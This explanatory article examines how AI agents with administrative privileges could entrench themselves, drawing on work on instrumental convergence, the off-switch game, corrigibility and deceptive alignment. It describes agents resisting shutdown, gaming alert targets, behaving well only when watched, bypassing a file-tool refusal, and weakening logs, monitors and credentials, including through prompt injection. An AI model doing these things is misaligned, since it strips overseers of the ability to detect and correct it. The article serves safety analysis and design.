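# Self-entrenchment by AI agents with administrative privileges

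## Administrative authority and the meaning of self-entrenchment

Self-entrenchment is an AI agent's use of its authority over computer systems in a way that makes its own position harder to inspect, correct or end. The subject lies between AI safety and computer security. It has become a practical matter because companies now let agents do the work of system administrators, and an agent that installs updates and replaces expired passwords often has the authority to change the records and controls that people use to supervise it. An agent with enough permissions can entrench itself even if the model is neither unusually capable nor hostile.

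### From model to administrator

A language model by itself takes in text and predicts what text comes next. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a function with no side effects and no lasting state. The model becomes an agent when ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions specified in the model's output. The harness usually logs those actions too.

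*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition from the programmer Simon Willison: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program that the harness can run, such as a web search or a system command. The loop starts with an event, such as a warning that a server's disk is nearly full. The harness assembles a prompt from the warning, the agent's standing instructions, its saved notes and a description of each tool, and passes it to the model. The model's output requests a command that lists the largest files. The harness runs the command and appends the result to the text, and the model produces its next output from the longer text, perhaps a request to delete old temporary files. The loop continues until the model's output marks the task as finished or the harness reaches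 its step limit.

The harness carries out the model's requests with the permissions of the account it runs under, unless some check intervenes. An ordinary account can change its owner's files and little else, while an administrator account can create and delete other accounts, grant and withdraw permissions, install software, stop running programs and edit the settings that decide what the system records. This authority is called administrative privilege. *The AI Agent Explosion Is Breaking PAM* (privileged access management), from the professional association ISACA, recommends human approval for changes to user privileges and for password resets by a customer-support agent, though such resets are part of an operations agent's job.

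People who supervise an administrator, human or artificial, rely on a few parts of the system. A log is a chronological record of events. A credential is what a person or program presents to prove that it may do something, such as a password, a key or a temporary token. A monitor is a program that sends an alert when certain conditions occur. A shutdown path is the series of steps for stopping the agent, which may include ending its process, cancelling its credentials and disabling whatever would restart it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on the power to halt AI systems, argues that an AI system differs from other engineered systems, such as boilers, because it can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it.

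Protecting logs and credentials depends on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string computed from a piece of data. Any change to the data almost certainly produces a different hash, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

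### A firm and its operations agent

A mid-sized firm might hand its computer operations to one agent. The agent would administer the servers, the log store that collects their records, and the credential service that issues and revokes passwords and keys. It would also maintain the rules that trigger alerts, the list of people who receive them, and the job scheduler, which starts programs, including the agent's own harness, at set times.

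The agent has two principals, meaning people on whose behalf it acts and who have the right to correct it. The head of operations gives it work, and the security officer reviews what it has done and can order its removal. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, uses "principal" more broadly, to cover Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and end users. An employee who asks the firm's agent for a new password would be a principal in that sense but isn't one here, because the employee has no authority to shut the agent down.

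To correct the agent, the two principals must be able to notice a problem, judge it, withdraw the agent's authority, stop the agent and restore the system. These abilities are their means of correction. At this firm, they notice problems through the alerts and judge them from the log store. They withdraw authority at the credential service, stop the agent at the scheduler, and restore the system from backups on the servers. The agent administers all of these. This arrangement is ordinary, because an operations team administers these systems and the firm gave the agent that team's job.

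### What counts as self-entrenchment

Lawyers and political scientists have long used the word entrenchment for something similar. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, define it most generally as political change becoming harder than it otherwise would be. They add that persistence alone does not prove entrenchment, since laws against homicide last because people continue to want them. Similarly, an agent that stays in place for years because it works well has not entrenched itself.

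For an AI agent, the definition has three conditions:

1. The agent uses authority that someone gave it or that it has acquired.
2. The resulting change weakens its principals' means of correction.
3. The effect outlasts the task.

"Weakens" implies a comparison. Levinson and Sachs show how hard it is to choose one in politics, where an arrangement can be compared with what a present majority wants or with how hard the arrangement was to create. For an agent, there is a simpler baseline, which is what the principals could do just before the change. If the firm gave its agent sole control of the log store on the first day, supervision is weak because of the firm's design, and the agent has not weakened it.

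The requirement that the effect outlast the task can be met even if the agent restores the setting that produced the effect. If the agent mutes alerts for twenty minutes during a database migration and then turns them back on, the principals are in the same position as before. If it instead pauses logging for those twenty minutes and then resumes it, the gap in the record is permanent unless something else was recording.

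An agent can also entrench itself without changing any rule about access. Levinson and Sachs distinguish formal entrenchment, through legal rules such as a supermajority requirement, from functional entrenchment, which makes change politically hard but leaves the rules alone. Their example of the second is Social Security, the American public pension: no legal barrier protects it from repeal, but the programme created a large group of people ready to defend it. The firm's agent could entrench itself formally by removing the security officer's right to revoke its key. It could also do so functionally, by rebuilding the payroll system so that nothing in it runs without the agent. The security officer would keep every permission but would hesitate to use them against the agent, because doing so could stop payroll.

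Levinson and Sachs conclude that once the definition of entrenchment includes functional entrenchment, the boundary with ordinary politics starts to fade. The same will happen with agents, since any useful system makes others depend on it. The boundary is easier to maintain when the definition applies to particular changes to the means of correction. Removing the only manual procedure for running payroll is such a change, while merely being useful is not.

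Self-entrenchment differs from a break-in. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) distinguished external penetration, which a barrier around the system can keep out, from the malicious user, whom the barrier doesn't stop because he already has legitimate access. An administrative agent has such access by design, whether or not it is malicious, so it can entrench itself without defeating any security controls. An agent might also break into a system, acquire authority there and then use that authority to secure its place, but only the last step is self-entrenchment.

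Talk alone doesn't count as self-entrenchment either. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) scores models for self-preservation with a rubric that counts both emotional or ethical appeals for the model's continued existence and concrete steps such as copying its weights (the numbers that make up the model) or sabotaging a replacement. Counting appeals is reasonable when measuring a disposition. But if the firm's agent writes to the head of operations that replacing it would be a mistake, both principals can still do everything they could do before, and they may have learned something from the message. Anthropic draws a similar line when it asks its models not to undermine people who act as a check on them, for instance by telling a model to stop, but says that this is not blind obedience.

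Routine maintenance is the hardest activity to distinguish from self-entrenchment, because it consists of the same operations. Administrators delete old logs, replace keys and retire noisy alerts every week. Most of this work leaves the means of correction intact. Replacing a key, for example, has no effect on them if the security officer can revoke the new key as easily as the old one. Some maintenance does reduce them, such as keeping logs for ninety days instead of a year. If the principals understood and made that decision, they have exercised their authority rather than lost it, and an agent that carries it out is doing its job. If the agent shortened the period on its own to save disk space, it has weakened the principals' ability to judge its past conduct.

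Self-entrenchment, as defined here, does not require intent. The agent that acted to save disk space counts, and so does one that mutes the alerts for a migration and then fails to restore them. Public law, by contrast, mostly treats entrenchment as an intentional strategy, as Levinson and Sachs note, though they add that the intention can be respectable.

The main reason is that the principals face the same difficulty whatever the agent intended. A security officer with nine months of missing records cannot investigate the agent, and learning that it was only tidying up would not bring the records back. The officer may not even be able to learn that, because the evidence about the agent's purpose was in the records. It is also unclear what intent would amount to in a model. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reviews tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research in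 which agents tried to avoid shutdown, and concludes that these results do not mean the systems want to survive. Someone who rejects that conclusion can still agree on whether a particular permission disappeared from a particular account.

A definition of self-entrenchment by effect covers both agents that entrench themselves deliberately and agents that do so by mistake. The difference matters once the principals have found the change, because a mistaken clean-up rule calls for a better rule, while an agent that deliberately concealed its actions probably shouldn't keep its role. But the principals can make that judgement only after detection, and safeguards that work only against agents with bad intentions would require somebody to identify those agents first.

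### Anderson's three tests

Anderson's answer to the malicious user was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the user or program making the attempt may do. Anderson required three things of it:

- Nothing can bypass it, so the check happens every time.
- Nothing that it governs can alter it.
- People can verify it, which means that it must be small enough for complete analysis and testing.

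The systems of the day did badly. On one Honeywell machine, the hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it lifted that restriction whenever the operating system acted for the program. The operating system and its supporting software contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken the system's security.

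Li and colleagues apply the same three tests to the safeguards around AI agents. Rules in the prompt fail all three because the model may not follow them, other text in the same input can override them, and nobody can verify a rule whose effect depends on a neural network. Mechanisms outside the model do better, and a sandbox on the host machine, which confines the whole agent, passes every test. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an operating-system layer beneath agents, also includes an external reference monitor among its five principles.

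Placing a monitor outside the model, however, does not guarantee that an administrative agent can't alter it. Suppose the firm installs a small program that compares each of the agent's commands with a list of permitted ones. The program is outside the model, checks every command, and is short enough for an engineer to read in an afternoon. But if the list is stored on a server that the agent administers, the agent can edit it. To pass the test on alteration, the monitor must be outside the agent's authority.

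### How much protection agents have

*Ring-0 by Default*, from October 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to count the protections that agents lack. Li and colleagues argue that agents have taken on the functions of an operating system, such as managing files, starting programs and saving state between sessions, without the protections added to operating systems over five decades. The title refers to ring 0, the most privileged mode of a processor, in which the core of an operating system runs.

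To test this, the study took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from standard operating-system textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in agents. It drew on the documentation and available source code of five systems (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT) and on research from 2022 to 2026. Starting from textbooks was a good choice because a list drawn from papers about agents would have left out the protections that nobody had thought to give agents.

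| Verdict | Meaning | Mechanisms | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 | Reading files |
| Degraded | Agents have the function, but what guards it is the model's compliance or a check with a way round it | 26 | Limits on where the agent may write |
| Missing | No counterpart found | 65 | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | Present, but with a different meaning | 14 | An audit log that the agent can rewrite |

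The paper also marks nine mechanisms as novel, meaning they raise a problem with no operating-system analogue. These marks overlap with the other verdicts, so they do not add to the total.

The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Experiments cover 25 of the mechanisms, and published work on agents covers another seven. The remaining 84 verdicts rest on the paper's own analysis of where each rule takes effect in the product, without a test of whether the rule holds. The experiments ran on three of the five systems, all with the same model and without a person at the keyboard, and the results are specific to particular product versions. They mostly supported the analysis. Sixteen verdicts were unchanged, seven became more precise, and two moved from missing to degraded. In one experiment, with a real model and the most permissive setting, Gemini CLI's file tool was supposed to refuse writes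 outside the agent's working folder. The agent completed the forbidden write by another route in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

If the 84 untested verdicts were wrong as often as the tested ones, about seven would change. If all seven were currently counted as missing, correcting them would reduce the missing total to 58, exactly half of the 116. This estimate is rough because Li and colleagues chose the 25 for being testable and hard to settle from documents, rather than at random. "Missing" also means that they found no counterpart, which does not prove that none exists. The count gives the lack of a debugger as much weight as the lack of a rule against reading other programs' passwords, so "56 per cent missing" should not be read as a measure of danger. The study reports no rates of successful attack.

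The location of the surviving protections matters more for an administrative agent. Only four of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are protections, and all four act at the boundary between the agent and its host machine. On a developer's laptop, that boundary provides some safety, because the operating system can confine the agent from outside even if there is little protection inside. But the firm's operations agent administers the host, so the study's title, a metaphor for an agent with an ordinary user's permissions, describes this agent almost literally. It may have the authority to change the boundary that Li and colleagues found to be in the best condition.

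## Why an agent might protect its own position

Authority over the host machine lets the firm's operations agent entrench itself, but gives no reason to expect that it will. The best-known argument that it will is that an agent can't finish its work once someone has removed it, so an agent with almost any goal has some motive to stay. Philosophers have found serious faults in this argument. But even an agent with no interest in survival can entrench itself, because bad targets, conflicting orders and planted instructions can all lead it to weaken its principals' ability to correct it.

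### The instrumental argument

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves from harm, acquire resources and guard their goals against modification. It called these tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. The word is a little misleading, because an agent can do these things simply as a means to its other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the example of people filling out tax returns, which they do because failing to would get in the way of other things they want, not because they have a drive to do it.

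Bostrom's version of the argument combines two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an agent's intelligence reveals little about its goals. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some intermediate goals improve the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such intermediate goal is staying in operation. If the firm's agent has the goal of keeping the servers running all year and the firm retires it in March, it can't pursue that goal for the rest of the year. It therefore has a reason to avoid retirement even if it doesn't value its own existence.

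Bostrom adds the qualification that a program can move to another machine or run as several copies, so the survival of any one copy may matter less to it than the survival of its goal. The firm's agent would have no instrumental reason to resist a successor that kept the servers running equally well, but it would have a reason to resist retraining that changed its goal. If the argument is right, we would expect agents to resist correction more than retirement.

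*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. It takes rationality to mean using suitable means to the goals one has. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it hasn't failed to take the means to any of its own goals. This seems right about what rationality requires, but a system that ranks actions by their predicted effect on its present goal will still rank abandoning that goal low, whether or not rationality demands it.

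### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of the argument. It models the agent's world as a finite set of states, each with a reward, and actions that move the agent between them. A policy specifies an action for every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The power of a state is roughly how much reward an optimal agent could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state with no exit has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

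In such a model, shutdown is usually a state the agent cannot leave. Suppose an agent can either enter shutdown or settle permanently in one of three other states, and each of the four states has a different reward. There are 24 ways to assign those rewards. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will enter shutdown in the six where shutdown has the largest reward and avoid it in the other 18. With 999 alternatives instead of three, it would avoid shutdown in 99.9 per cent of the assignments.

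Turner and colleagues consider every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among states. They prove that at least as many of these reassignments favour settling outside any given final state as favour settling in it. Since an agent can't leave shutdown, it can settle elsewhere only by never entering it. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost can reach only the "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of final configurations. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, including those that look nothing like the real score.

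The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds, and "most" counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained agents are rarely optimal in complicated settings, and that designers try to choose good rewards, so some rearrangements are much more likely than others. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

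Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to predicting whether an agent will avoid shutdown by counting the reward functions that favour doing so. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour entering it. So either designers can neutralise agents by offering them Dreamland, or a sophisticated agent would see that its states are all much the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. In the second case, we can't infer much about shutdown from the number of states either. Thorstad also objects that values don't arise from shuffling rewards among states. A person who helps an old lady across the street isn't lucky to have escaped a robber's values, even though swapping two numbers in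 a table of rewards would turn one set of values into the other.

The theorems hold despite these objections, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely an agent is to resist shutdown. That also requires knowing something about how training produces the agent's goals.

### Gallow's objection and the replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks how much we can infer about an agent if we know nothing about its goals. Gallow separates the claim that something would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue. A billion dollars would be useful to most people, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt demands a great deal and usually fails.

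Gallow then imagines Sia, an ideally rational superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires. Given any two available acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. With more options or a sequence of choices, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

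A bias towards having more choices can differ from a bias towards survival, as Gallow shows with a counterexample. Suppose an agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she faces the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so, all else being equal, the bias favours roulette. The biases may also be small. Someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. In a later exchange with commenters, Gallow added that an agent is more likely to choose a plan for gaining power because there are many such plans, but less likely to because they are unpredictable, and that it was unclear which effect would be larger.

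Gallow concedes that an agent that tends to preserve its desires may be unlikely to let people shut it down to change those desires, which is what the security officer would be trying to do.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) partly defends the original thesis. It uses decision trees to show that power, on several definitions, is a convergent goal, with no restriction on the agent's final goals. But Tarsney proves that no convergent goal can rank every pair of options. Often one option gives more power for some purposes and less for others, and then the thesis doesn't predict which the agent will choose. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. The operations agent has something like that over the firm's servers but not over the rest of the world, so the result applies to it best if its goals concern only the servers.

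Other replies question the assumption that an agent's goals are drawn at random. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance of an AI system's goals, and they regard the matter as still under investigation. *The Veto Variable* (2026) does not use a distribution over goals. It starts from premises about the agent's persistence and concludes that the possibility of a human override is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal, but it leaves the size of that disadvantage open. This is a large gap, because a tiny disadvantage would give the agent hardly any reason to act.

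Much of this dispute concerns a stronger claim than self-entrenchment requires. Thorstad disputes that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Gallow disputes that catastrophe is the default outcome. An agent might remove one person's right to revoke its key just because it finds the change useful and sees little downside, and with administrative privileges the change may take a single command. Gallow would answer that how much downside the agent sees depends on what it cares about, and this seems right. An agent that gives weight to its principals' ability to correct it would see a serious downside in the same command. The instrumental argument therefore supplies a possible motive, but the strength of that motive depends on what competing values the agent learned in training.

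### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines what could give a robot a reason to let a human switch it off. In its model, a robot is considering an action that affects a human. It can act at once, bypassing the human's off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but isn't sure what that is.

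Suppose the firm's agent plans to replace the credential service overnight. It estimates a 0.8 probability that the replacement works, which is worth +10 to the firm, and a 0.2 probability that it locks the staff out, which is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the agent instead defers to a security officer who knows whether the replacement will work, the officer allows a good replacement and stops a bad one, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. Leaving its off switch working therefore gains the agent 4. This gain comes from the officer's information, which an agent that aims to do what is best for the firm will try to use.

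Now suppose the officer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the replacement is good or bad. A good replacement then goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth 0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e. If e is greater than one third, this is less than 4, the value of bypassing the officer, so the agent expects to do better by bypassing.

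The error rate that the agent can tolerate falls quickly as its confidence rises:

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a perfect human | Error rate above which deferring loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing by deferring to a human, because it already knows what a perfectly rational human would decide. Any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for such an agent only if the human is perfectly rational. They don't consider this a defect in every case, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

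The constant error rate in this example is a simplification. In the original model, the human errs less when more is at stake, which strengthens the case for deferring. If the officer wrongly blocked a good replacement 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly allowed a bad one only 12 per cent of the time, deferring would still be worth about 5.4. Deferring can benefit the agent only because the human's decision depends on whether the action is good. The agent would never gain by exposing itself to a switch that worked at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

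Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model covers a single decision and that the human is the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn about the goal from that source and then decide. Designers also can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, since an agent with no idea what people want isn't much use. One might add that an administrative agent can affect the officer's error rate. The officer judges the proposal from records that the agent maintains, so if the agent keeps poor records, the officer will make more mistakes and the agent will have less reason to defer.

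### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues used the title word for an agent's willingness to cooperate when people try to correct it. They studied the narrower problem of how to give an agent a goal and a shutdown button so that the button works but otherwise makes no difference. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out three requirements for a solution: people can safely turn the agent off with the button, the agent neither blocks nor forces its use, and the agent pursues its objectives effectively the rest of the time.

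Meeting all three is surprisingly hard. Suppose the agent expects to earn 10 by carrying on, and its designers reward it with 5 for shutting down on command. It then gains by keeping people away from the shutdown button. If they raise the reward to 15, it gains by getting someone to press the button, perhaps by behaving alarmingly. Only an exact match removes both incentives. Soares and colleagues considered adjusting the reward so that it always matches, but this makes the agent indifferent to shutdown, so it has no reason to keep the button working. If the firm's agent were clearing out old scripts and the shutdown script was among them, its goal would give it no reason to keep that script.

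In the off-switch game, which belongs to the cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) family of models, the agent benefits from a working switch because it treats the human's decision as evidence about what is valuable. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that this benefit is fragile. If a programmer's mistake has ruled out the true goal from the start, the evidence can't lead the agent to it. The agent is then certain and wrong, and it has no reason to defer when people most need the switch.

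Carey concluded that designers should look for agents that obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. For example, obedience could depend on one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on the agent's whole model of human preferences being right. Anderson's third requirement for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to analyse completely, reflects similar reasoning.

### Routes that need no wish to survive

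In all of these models, an agent picks actions to serve a goal, which Thorstad notes may not be a good description of real AI systems. The following routes to self-entrenchment don't depend on that assumption. They require only that the agent administer the systems used to correct it, so that its ordinary work can damage them.

The simplest reason is probably pressure to score well on a task. Suppose a firm judges its agent by the number of open alerts at the end of each day. The agent can lower that number by fixing faults or by raising the thresholds at which alerts go off, and its score improves either way. Thorstad recounts a small experiment in which a simulated agent was rewarded for having few visibly dry tomato plants. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Researchers call this specification gaming. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that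 found strong evidence of it across many systems, but no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking. However, the review is older than most agents with administrative access.

A badly specified goal can also lead an agent to protect its position, even when nobody is scoring its performance. If the firm tells its agent to restart any service that stops, and the list of services includes the agent's own harness, the agent will undo its own shutdown. The agent is following a rule that somebody forgot to qualify, but to the security officer it looks like the agent is resisting shutdown.

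An agent can also learn a goal that works in training but fails in new situations. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers moved it to a world full of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Likewise, an operations agent trained only on cases where a lost connection was a fault might restore a connection that the security officer had cut on purpose.

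Thorstad thinks such examples reveal little about language models, which understand instructions much better than simple game-playing agents do. He gave GPT-4o, by then no longer a leading model, the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is a fair reply to stories about monstrous misunderstandings. It is less reassuring here, because infecting humanity is obviously wrong, while a potentially harmful change such as raising an alert threshold is usually routine maintenance. A model may also behave differently three hours into a difficult migration than its answer to a direct question suggests.

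An agent that is trying to obey may also protect its position when its instructions conflict. For example, the head of operations might tell it to let nothing interrupt payroll before Friday, and on Thursday the security officer might order it to stop and hand over its credentials. If the agent gives priority to the earlier instruction, it may refuse the order or make its payroll credentials temporarily impossible to revoke. Its loyalty to one principal would then have weakened the other's ability to correct it. An agent that is uncertain about what the firm wants may still do this, because the two people it would defer to disagree.

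Finally, the instruction may come from an attacker. An operations agent reads support tickets, error messages and web pages, and anyone who can write to one of these can plant text that the model may treat as an order. This is called prompt injection. An attacker who wants lasting access has good reason to ask for changes that don't benefit the agent but make it harder to correct, such as an extra administrator account or an exception in what the system records.

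### Why good behaviour is weak evidence of loyalty

Watching an agent for a while works reasonably well for finding out whether it will protect its position by some of the routes above. For example, an agent that games its targets will often do so openly, because it isn't trying to hide anything.

Observed behaviour is a poor guide to the loyalty of an agent that behaves well only when watched. *Institutional AI* describes how training might produce such an agent. If a model has developed a goal that its developers don't share, and it can foresee that they will modify it when they find out, it has an instrumental reason to perform well in training and pursue its own goal later. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Under observation, the model would take the same actions as an agent that supports its principals, because it would not yet benefit from opposing them.

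Observation might do little to settle whether an agent is only waiting. Suppose the security officer starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that it is. If a waiting agent never slips up while someone is watching, a year of perfect conduct leaves the suspicion at 10 per cent, because both kinds of agent were certain to behave perfectly. If a waiting agent has a 1 per cent chance of giving itself away each week, it has about a 59 per cent chance of getting through the year undetected, and a year of perfect conduct lowers the suspicion only to about 6 per cent.

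This problem can arise without elaborate scheming, because an agent may have learned one habit for conditions like those of its tests and another for conditions the tests never included. Testers can stage situations in which the agent appears to be unobserved, but this helps only if the agent can't tell them from real ones. An administrative agent is also unusually well placed to know when it is being watched, since it maintains the alert rules and knows which actions trigger them. Examining the model's internals would be better than inferring its goals from its behaviour, but as Thorstad notes, even current systems remain difficult to interpret.

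### Training for loyalty, or relying on it less

One answer is to train agents to support correction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude is the most explicit attempt. It says that during the present phase of AI development, when Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give not undermining appropriate human oversight priority even over its broader ethical judgement. Anthropic's stated reason is that training is imperfect, so a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to be able to notice and fix.

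In the off-switch game, an agent defers when it calculates that the human's judgement will improve the result, so a confident agent stops deferring. Anthropic wants its models to prioritise human oversight even when they are confident in their own judgement, because a model with flawed values could be just as confident as one with good values. Training also affects behaviour in situations that no rule covers. An agent that really cares whether its principals can correct it would check, before rebuilding a payroll system, that someone else could still run it.

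An agent's priority on oversight is meant to insure against imperfect training, but it comes from that same training. If training can produce flawed values, it can also produce a flawed commitment to oversight, and good behaviour won't reliably reveal the flaw. The commitment may also be sincere but too narrow. A model might stop whenever a person tells it to, yet not recognise that shortening the log-retention period also weakens oversight. An agent's loyalty to its principals also doesn't protect against an attacker who convincingly imitates one.

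The other answer is to arrange the system so that less depends on the agent's character. If the firm takes away the option of acting at once, the operations agent can only propose the new credential service or switch itself off. Proposing the service means deferring to the officer, which is worth 8 − 12e, where e is the officer's error rate. Switching off is worth 0, so the agent will defer unless the officer is wrong more than two thirds of the time. Even the agent that was certain its action was good will now wait. The arrangement doesn't depend on the agent being uncertain, humble or loyal, and it works equally well whether the agent has a bad target or is following an attacker's instruction.

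Requiring the officer's approval can leave the firm worse off, however. If the officer is wrong half the time, the firm gets 2 from the proposal instead of the 4 it would have got by letting the agent go ahead. Whatever enforces the approval must also be outside the agent's authority, like any other monitor, and if a second agent administers it, the firm then depends on that agent's character. A structural safeguard also covers only the changes its designers thought of. The firm can put the log store and the power to revoke credentials out of the agent's reach, because it can list them in advance, but it can't list every way the agent could rebuild payroll so that nobody else can run it.

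Structural safeguards therefore suit the short list of records and controls that are always needed to correct an agent, because people can check who has authority over them without knowing the agent's motives. People have to rely more on training to address dependence that builds up through useful projects, where no single permission changes and only someone who understands the project would see the problem.

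## How changes to logs, monitoring, credentials and shutdown paths weaken correction

The records and controls that belong on that short list depend on what people must do when an agent goes wrong. The firm's two principals must carry out five steps: notice the problem, judge it, withdraw the agent's authority, stop the agent and restore what it changed. In an emergency they may change the order, for instance by stopping the agent before investigating, but they can't safely skip a step. If they stop the agent without finding out what it did, they won't know what to restore.

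Withdrawing an agent's authority and stopping the agent are separate steps, and either can fail while the other works. A program that has already logged in may keep working after someone cancels its password, and a stopped program may restart and log in again if nobody cancelled its password. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with cyber agencies from four other countries, warns about systems that check an agent's permissions only at start-up, because an attacker can exploit an outdated permission.

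### Logs and monitoring

Logs matter most for judging what an agent has done. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the American standards institute, requires log records to establish what kind of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome and who was involved. Without a record of who was involved, a security officer may learn that somebody created an administrator account but not whether it was the agent. The catalogue counts log settings as audit information, along with the records themselves. This is sensible because an agent can weaken a log without changing any entries, by reducing the kinds of event the system records or how long it keeps them.

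Restoring from a backup also depends on logs, because the officer needs to know the last day the systems were sound. Without that date, the officer must choose between an old backup, which loses good work, and a recent one, which may contain the fault.

If the agent has changed the firm's log, other organisations still have some evidence. The bank has a record of payments, and the hosting company has a record of connections to the servers. These records cover only what crossed the firm's boundary, so the bank can confirm a payment but can't show which support ticket led the agent to make it. They also expire, so if the hosting company keeps its records for 90 days and the officer starts looking 100 days after the trouble began, the first ten days are missing. For some agents, outside records may be most of the available evidence. Pirch and colleagues found no system logging in three of the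 four open-source agents they examined, and only partial logging in the fourth.

Even an intact log can be misleading about who was responsible. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's identity. The resulting log entries look like the agent's ordinary work.

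Noticing a problem depends mainly on monitoring. If the agent raises an alert threshold or changes who receives the alerts, the principals can no longer treat a lack of alerts as good evidence that nothing went wrong. They may still hear from people the agent doesn't control, such as an employee whose pay is wrong or an accountant puzzled by an invoice. But these reports tend to arrive late and cover only problems that bother somebody.

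Changes to monitoring are fairly easy to repair while the logs are intact. The officer can run the old alert rules over the stored records and see which alerts would have gone off. The lasting damage comes from delay, because logs and backups keep expiring while the change goes unnoticed.

### Credentials and shutdown paths

An agent can make its authority harder to withdraw by gaining a credential the principals don't know about, or by removing one they need. The officer also has to log in to stop the agent or restore systems, so losing a credential can hinder both. Outside services that accept the firm's keys may record each use themselves, so a key missing from the firm's list can still appear in their records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing any key that isn't in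 it. If the firm's agent maintains the registry, however, the officer would only be comparing one of the agent's lists with another.

A stray credential becomes harder to remove over time, because a program with administrative privileges can use it to issue others. After a week there may be one extra account to cancel, but after six months the program may have used that account to issue keys to dozens of other programs. Some of those programs may do useful work, and cancelling all the keys would break them.

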